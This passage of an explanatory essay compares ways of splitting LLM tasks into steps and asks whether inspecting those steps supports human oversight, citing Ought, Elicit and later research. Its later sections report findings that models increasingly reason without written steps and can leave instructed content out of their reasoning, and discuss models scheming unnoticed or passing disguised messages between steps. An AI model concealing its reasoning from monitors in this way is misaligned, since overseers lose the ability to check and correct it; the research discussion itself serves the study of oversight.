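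Most questions about one paper involve only a few dependent steps, which favours a single call. Other research also suggests that the structure of the task matters more than the number of agents. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with three general methods for dividing work among agents, using the same tools and model. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the single agent completed 77% of command-line tasks, while the other methods completed 67–71%. On everyday tasks, the single agent scored 54% and the others scored 60%, 66% and 53%. Actions in command-line work tend to depend on earlier ones, whereas parts of the everyday tasks could proceed separately. On research tasks, two of the three methods beat the single agent by 2 to 3 points, but all three used 16–39% more input tokens.

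*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations and likewise found that coordination lowers performance when it doesn't suit the task. Extra computation can also explain some of the apparent gains from using several agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and groups the same number of reasoning tokens, and the single agents matched or beat the groups on questions that combine several facts.

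Much of this research used general methods for dividing work, so it is weaker evidence about workflows that an expert designs for one task. Anchan and Sen cite a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which an expert-designed decomposition raised GPT-5's score on a context-heavy task from 57.0 to 96.5, while six automated frameworks failed on the same task. Someone who knows a task's structure can therefore still improve results a great deal.

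### Very long tasks

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle provides the clearest case for a fixed workflow. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. Models that attempted the whole puzzle in one go usually failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. They had GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, make one move per call, giving it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. They sampled each move several times, threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted a move once it led every alternative by three votes.

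If a single answer is correct with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of getting all s steps right with a required lead of k votes is

P = [1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, close to what Meyerson and colleagues measured, its chance of making a million correct moves without voting is practically zero. Accepting each move only once it leads by three votes raises that chance to about 99.9%.

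The conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance, and an ordinary program could have solved the puzzle. But voting could help with other steps that have a few possible answers. In Ought's placebo workflow, one mistaken "No" about any paragraph could override every "Yes". If the model made that mistake once in 100 tries, repeating the question until one answer led by three votes would reduce the error rate to about one in a million, but would take at least three times as many calls. This assumes the mistakes are independent, but a model that misreads a sentence once may well misread it again.

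### Letting the model choose the steps

A developer can also leave the decomposition to the model. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues store the text as a variable in a Python program instead of putting it in the prompt. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, sends pieces to other model calls, and combines the results. The table compares GPT-5 working alone to GPT-5 choosing its own steps and using the smaller GPT-5 mini for the pieces. The figures in brackets are average costs per task.

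| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 choosing its steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about computer code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24% ($0.13) | 62% ($0.11) |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0%, too long to fit | 91% ($0.99) |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44% ($0.14) | 56% ($0.43) |
| OOLONG with pairs | 32,000 | 0.1% ($0.16) | 58% ($0.33) |

The gains were large, but costs varied widely. On OOLONG, the standard deviation of the cost was $0.85, about twice the average, because some runs were much longer than others.

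Human advice about the steps still helped. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 39% alone, 51% when it chose its own steps, and 66% when the researchers added hints on how to split up the problems. In mathematics, choosing its own steps lowered the model's score from 26% to 6%, and adding the hints raised it to 32%.

Results also depend on the model. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the study with 20 questions per condition. On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2's score rose from 0% to 42% when it chose its own steps, but Kimi K2's fell from 87% to 60%. The DeepSeek gain is less impressive than it looks because, according to Wang's notes, the model had found the answers in one 0% run but gave them in the wrong format. On the simple task of finding a hidden phrase, both models scored 100% when asked directly and 85–90% when they chose their own steps.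 DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 to 89 seconds.

### Elicit and ICE since 2022

Elicit became a separate company in September 2023. According to a statement by Ought's board, Ought sold Elicit its intellectual property, most of the staff moved to the new company, and Ought kept a share in it. The board expected Ought's own operations to be minimal for the next few years. Elicit announced $9 million in seed funding at the time and said more than 200,000 researchers used it every month.

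In 2024 Elicit still relied on preset questions, which it tested against verified answers. It has since added an agent that chooses the steps for each request. The company has also claimed to be 13–26% more accurate than trained research staff at extracting data, and Bianchi and colleagues cite this claim as a reason for doing an independent test. In their comparison, Elicit added correct information that the human reviewers had left out in 29% of cases, but nearly half of these were about the study design.

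ICE is probably no longer maintained. In November 2024, the latest version on Ought's package page was 0.5.0, which still warned that its functions could change at any time. It supported Python only up to version 3.11, although Python 3.12 had been out for a year. With little activity expected at Ought, a developer starting now would be safer with an actively supported trace viewer.

### Choosing between the three

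| Condition | Single call | Hand-built workflow | Model chooses its steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of material | One paper, or a few | Too long to use well in one call, with a structure the developer knows | Too long to use well in one call, with a structure that varies |
| Citations | Citations for the final answer are enough | Every step needs a recorded source | A log of each run is enough |
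| Cost per answer | Has to be low | Can be higher but must be predictable | Can vary a lot between runs |
| Stability of the question | Changes often | Stays the same across many papers | Changes often and needs different steps each time |
| Reference answers | Few or none | Enough to diagnose failures and test repairs | Enough to check accuracy and cost |

If these conditions conflict, length should come first, because a single call can't use text that doesn't fit in the context window. Reference answers come next, because without them a developer can't tell whether a workflow is better than a single call, and so has little reason to build one for accuracy alone.

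A developer could start with a single call that includes the whole paper, a definition of a complete answer, a few demonstrations and a request for line citations. If it does badly on the test cases, the developer could then look for the most common errors. If answers leave out details, the instructions need improving. If the model often assigns figures to the wrong trial arm, the developer could try a separate call for each arm, including the whole paper each time so that no step loses the context. The extra calls are worth keeping only if they beat the single call on held-out papers by enough to justify their cost.

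## What inspecting the steps does for human oversight

Ought hoped that visible steps would improve safety as well as help developers raise accuracy. Reppert and colleagues write that if language models came to run the loop themselves, it could keep AI systems "interpretable and safe" on increasingly complex tasks. The case studies show that reading the steps helps a developer repair a workflow, but they provide much less evidence about whether reading them lets people supervise a system whose answers they can't check.

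### Supervising with the answer in hand

Reppert and colleagues define supervision as checking the outputs or behaviour of individual steps. They list four purposes for it: repairing the workflow's design, catching errors while it runs, deciding whether to trust a final answer, and producing feedback to train a model. They also ask who does the checking and whether that person or model knows the right answer.

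| Situation | Purpose | Who checks the steps | Does the checker know the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought's case studies | Repair the workflow | The developer | Yes |
| An answer about a new paper | Decide whether to trust it | The user | No, but the user can read the paper |
| A summary of several papers | Catch errors | A language model | No, but it has the sources |
| A thirty-year forecast | Decide whether to trust it | A person or a model | No, and nobody can look it up |

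Ought's 2022 argument for process supervision was largely about cases like the forecast, where nobody can observe the outcome in time, but the case studies tested only the first row of the table.

In the case studies, people could read all the steps, but Ought used final accuracy to decide which repairs to keep. It kept demonstrations in the generation step because they raised accuracy, and left out pruning because it mostly didn't. This is a kind of outcome supervision, applied to the program's design instead of the model's parameters. For a long-range forecast there would be no accuracy score, so the developer would have to choose between designs by judging the reasoning alone.

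The placebo workflow suggests that inspecting the steps could either help or mislead human overseers. Its questions about trial arms added almost nothing, but a developer without reference answers might well have favoured them because they resembled careful human reasoning. However, a careful reader of the traces could have caught the mistake about blinding that made the questions useless, even without knowing the right answer.

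Omissions are harder to catch by inspecting the steps. When the Elicit baseline missed adherence information, its reply "not mentioned" was correct for the paragraph it had selected. Comparing the two would not reveal the error, so a user would have to search the rest of the paper to find it. With a forecast, there may be no document to search for a consideration that the workflow missed.

Researchers could test whether people can supervise a workflow without knowing the right answers by hiding those answers from its developers. The developers would repair the workflow using only its traces, and someone else would then score it against the hidden answers. If accuracy rose about as much as in Ought's case studies, that would be some evidence that people can improve a system by judging its reasoning. Ought had the papers, the answers and the tool for such a test, but Reppert and colleagues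 don't report one.

### Steps that the final score doesn't train

The best reply to this criticism is that Ought's case for safety rested less on catching errors than on how the system is built. In Ought's August 2022 AMA, a reader worried that AI capable of planning through vague problems was the very danger to avoid. Staff replied that a leading argument for expecting catastrophe assumes end-to-end training on one feedback signal, usually from human ratings. Developers can't use such a signal to tell a model with the right intentions from one that behaves well only during training. If developers don't train the parts together, no shared score rewards one part for helping another in ways that people can't see.

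Staff called this approach "interpretability-by-construction". A developer combines small models that do known jobs, instead of training one large model and then trying to work out what it learned.

The case studies met this condition. Ought changed prompts and code but left text-davinci-002 unchanged. It trained only one model, which selected paragraphs, and used labels for that step alone. The final score played no part in that training, so it couldn't lead the model to pass disguised messages to the generation step.

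The reader then asked whether the models inside the steps might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what people intended. Staff replied that smaller models are less likely to scheme unnoticed, and that well-defined tasks make it easier to collect feedback and test for failures. This reply is less reassuring if a large model has the most influence, and at Elicit a large model now plans the work.

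It's also unclear why developers would keep the parts separate if joint training gave better results. Ought argued in April 2022 that an advanced process-based system could protect its own structure by having one part reject another's proposed change if it would raise the overall score but blur a component's role. A reader asked why anyone running the system would include such a rule, given the strong pressure to optimise for the outcome. The reader thought modular systems were more likely to succeed because of lower costs, since a developer can train a general component, such as a vision network for robots, once and reuse it in many products.

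Automated repair brings some of this pressure back, because systems like HarnessFix test changes and keep those that improve results. The prompts and code remain readable, but after many rounds of this selection, some might work for reasons nobody understands. A person could then read every step and still misjudge what each one contributes.

### When a visible step causes the answer

Inspecting a step helps oversight only if the step helped produce the answer. A model that writes a chain of thought in a single call may give a sound argument but have chosen its answer on other grounds. Reppert and colleagues describe a way to avoid this. One call writes the reasoning, and a later call receives it without any other information that would let it solve the task directly, so the later call has to rely on the reasoning.

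Ought's generation step came close to this arrangement, but a model can also answer from its training data when a trial is well known, and including the paper's title in the prompt might make this more likely. A developer could check by changing "dextrose" to "saline" in the paragraph from the vitamin C paper. If the model still answers "dextrose", it isn't relying on the paragraph.

In 2023, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, measured how much difference separate calls make. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and compared three ways of reasoning:

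- In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one call.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them, still in one call.
- In factored decomposition, it writes subquestions, answers each in a fresh context, and then uses the results to answer the original question.

One example question is whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. With factored decomposition, the model answers separate questions about what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is, how big a Great Dane is, and how big a kangaroo's pouch is. The prompt about the pouch doesn't mention a dog, so the model can't adjust its estimate to fit a conclusion it has already reached.

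Radhakrishnan and colleagues then tested faithfulness, which is how well the written reasoning reflects the way the model reached its answer. In one test they cut the reasoning short at each step and asked for an answer. In another they put a mistake into a step, had the model regenerate the reasoning from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. They also had the user suggest a wrong answer, to see whether the model would follow the suggestion without mentioning it.

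| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one call | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

A higher sensitivity score means the model needed more of its reasoning to reach the same answer. Separate calls did best on all three tests. They were about 4 points less accurate than chain of thought, but slightly more accurate than giving the model worked examples and asking for an answer directly (79.7%). In another test, where the correct answer in every worked example was "A", the three methods differed little.

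The wrong suggestion probably had less effect with separate calls because the prompts for the subquestions didn't contain it. The final call contained both the suggestion and the original question, so the model could still ignore the subanswers and follow the suggestion. About two-thirds of the planted mistakes left the answer unchanged. Some of these mistakes may not have mattered to the question, so the model didn't necessarily ignore its reasoning two-thirds of the time. All three tests are indirect because nobody can observe the model's true reasoning and compare it with what the model wrote.

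When ordinary code produces the final answer, a developer can be surer which steps determined it than when a model does. Ought's placebo workflow combined its verdicts with a fixed rule that no model could override, so a developer could work out exactly which verdicts mattered, rather than having to guess as they would with a chain of thought.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

Separate calls show what passes between steps, but the reasoning within a step can stay hidden. The amount of reasoning that models can do without writing anything down has grown quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this by giving models mathematics problems without letting them write out their working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier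 models that AISI tested could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, though they had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use, without such instructions.

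AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents these results as part of a wider trend found in pre-release testing. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. In May 2026, AISI had still judged that existing oversight methods largely worked, but warned that they depended on features, such as text-based reasoning, that might not last.

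In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes in model architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does, can increase its control over what its written reasoning contains. A model's ability to reason without written steps and its control over its written reasoning are both imperfect signs of how well people can monitor it, but Pachocki and colleagues conclude that monitoring through written reasoning will get harder as models become more intelligent.

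A short prompt no longer guarantees a simple step in a workflow. In 2022, a model given one paragraph and one question could do little more than read the paragraph. A current model might weigh many considerations in the same step and return only "Yes".

The developer can control what information each step receives and compare its output with its input. This works well for checking whether a paragraph mentions a placebo, because anyone can read the paragraph, but badly for judging whether a policy is likely to succeed, even if the prompt and answer are just as short. If the model doesn't write out its reasoning about the policy, a supervisor sees only the facts it received and its conclusion.

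### Checking claims without reference answers

After the case studies, two researchers at Elicit tried a form of supervision that does without a reference answer for each case. George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, had a language model check summaries for hallucinations, which they defined as claims that the supplied sources don't support. It works as follows:

1. A model splits the summary into separate claims.
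2. For each claim, a model reads the source and estimates the probability that the claim is correct.
3. The program multiplies the probabilities together and compares the result with a threshold.

In symbols,

P(summary) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim n)

Multiplying the claims' probabilities assumes that errors in different claims are independent. It also makes long summaries look worse. Ten claims with a probability of 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, and twenty give 0.36.

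George and Stuhlmüller tested the method on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a public dataset that pairs accurate summaries with subtly false ones. They used another 1,000 items with known labels to set the threshold, so the method needed some reference answers for setup, but not for each new summary.

| Checking model | Chain of thought | Separate check of each claim |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 61.2% | 71.2% |
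| GPT-4 | 75.5% | 76.2% |

Splitting up the check raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 10 points. Writing out and checking every claim in a single prompt scored only 63.3%, so most of the gain came from using separate calls. With GPT-4, the gain over chain of thought was 0.7 points, or 28 items, which could easily be chance. This matches the question-answering results, where better models reduced the need for separate steps.

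They then applied the method to a task from Elicit, in which a model summarises eight abstracts to answer a user's question. To save computation, they treated each sentence as one claim and checked only sentences with citations. GPT-4 flagged an average of 1.26 unsupported claims in each of its own summaries. After it revised the summaries using criticisms of the flagged sentences, the average fell to 0.69.

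George and Stuhlmüller inspected about 100 of the checked claims by hand. They agreed with GPT-4 every time it had labeled a claim supported, but only 66% of the time when it had labeled one unsupported. They therefore multiplied both averages by two-thirds, which gave an estimated fall from 0.84 to 0.46 errors per summary.

The size of this improvement is uncertain, because the same method produced the criticisms and counted the errors afterwards. A model that rewrites whatever the checker objects to will usually get fewer objections, even where the original sentence was fine. The correction is also valid only if the checker is right equally often before and after revision. Having people grade a sample of the original and revised summaries, without telling them which was which, would have given a more reliable figure.

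Still, some of the effect is probably real. Simply asking GPT-4 to identify and correct the false claims in its summary made the summary worse, raising the number of detected errors from 1.55 to 2.13. Criticising one sentence at a time produced more useful advice.

People may not be much better at finding unsupported claims. When Elicit gave this task to contractors without specialist knowledge, they agreed with each other only 38% of the time. George and Stuhlmüller admit they would probably have missed many of the errors without GPT-4's explanations. A typical one was citing two abstracts for a claim that only one supported. Model-written criticism is therefore valuable, but relying on it meant that the hand check wasn't fully independent of the model.

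Factored Verification finds only some of the errors that matter for oversight. It can find a claim in a summary that goes beyond the abstracts, but not a finding the summary left out or a mistake in the original study. A forecast also has no set of sources that would settle whether each claim is true.

### Wentworth's objection and the replies

All this assumes that people or models can split hard problems into parts that make sense separately. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that they mostly can't. As evidence, he noted that companies have long had strong incentives to divide up intellectual work, yet anyone who has worked in one knows how much is lost when people communicate. He also argued that a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract together would usually do worse than a business owner who is also an expert in contracts. He said he was deliberately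 arguing one side.

Wentworth also cited an experiment by Ought as a failure. Goldhaber and Evans describe it in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming problems, and each had ten minutes before passing the notes and code to someone new. They started 40 problems and solved four.

This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of the problems got no more time than a single programmer might have needed. The volunteers spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans don't draw firm conclusions, since practice or better software might have helped. On one problem, the players quickly built on each other's work and found the answer. On another, a chain of 41 players failed, probably because of one faulty line that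 nobody found in the ten minutes they each had. One player recalled making the most progress when the previous player had left a clear, self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The replies to Wentworth focused mostly on differences between companies and groups of AI models. Copies of one model needn't compete for promotion or credit. A developer can also design one careful way for them to work together and reuse it for every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. Others pointed out that groups of people regularly achieve things that no individual could.

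Wentworth answered that small teams with shared goals have trouble coordinating too, because much of the difficulty lies in passing on information. He also worried that if each level of a very large system of models passes up the answers it finds most convincing, those that reach the top may be the most persuasive, whether or not they are correct. Every step could still be readable and look reasonable to the person inspecting it.

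Wentworth accepted that some problems divide well, including many in manufacturing. Questions about papers probably do too, since finding the relevant passages is fairly separate from using them to answer. Ought's results therefore don't refute his objection, which was about whether nearly all the problems in making advanced AI safe can be divided, including those that come up while dividing the others. The more recent comparisons of workflows with single models give him some support, because splitting a task often lowered accuracy when its parts depended on each other. They also show that a person who understands a task's structure can sometimes divide it very well.

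### Ought's forecast and later training

In April 2022, Ought still considered it "up in the air" whether process supervision or outcome-based training would win for a given task. By the time they published the case studies, Reppert and colleagues expected outcome-based training to overtake process supervision unless better infrastructure appeared.

The early evidence was mixed. In 2023, OpenAI researchers found that a model trained on labels for individual steps was better at identifying correct solutions to mathematics problems than one trained only on final answers. But the reasoning models that followed, which write long chains of thought before they answer, relied heavily on rewards for results. The Chinese company DeepSeek publicly described its training in detail when it released its R1 model in January 2025. On mathematics and programming problems, it mainly rewarded correct final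 answers, along with the required format. It had also tried scoring the steps, but concluded that the benefit didn't justify the extra computation.

The forecast was therefore broadly right about performance, at least for problems with checkable answers. Other leading companies publish less about their training, so the exact balance between rewards for outcomes and for steps in current models isn't public.

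However, outcome-based training did not immediately make reasoning unreadable. Reasoning models write much of their working in ordinary language, and OpenAI has monitored them partly by reading it. But this readability is mostly a by-product of how the models work, and developers have no guarantee that it will last. Ought had warned that training everything towards one score would eventually make the parts lose their separate meanings. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, which is consistent with that warning but doesn't show that models use this control to mislead anyone.

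Rewarding the steps instead wouldn't automatically solve the problem, because a model rewarded for steps that a supervisor approves of may learn to write convincing steps whether or not they produce its answer. Ought's workflows avoided this because Ought used the traces to repair the program, not to train the model.

Better infrastructure appeared, including trace viewers and systems that rewrite workflows automatically, but it didn't reverse the trend. A direct call to a current model is now the better starting point for most questions about a single paper, so weak tools were probably not the main obstacle.

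Ought said the world would probably be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome-based training, when AI became powerful enough to transform the economy. Reasoning models have moved in the opposite direction. Readable steps remain mainly in the programs around the models. For example, people can inspect the program that Elicit's agent writes for each request, but the agent chooses what to write using a model that developers can't inspect in the same way.
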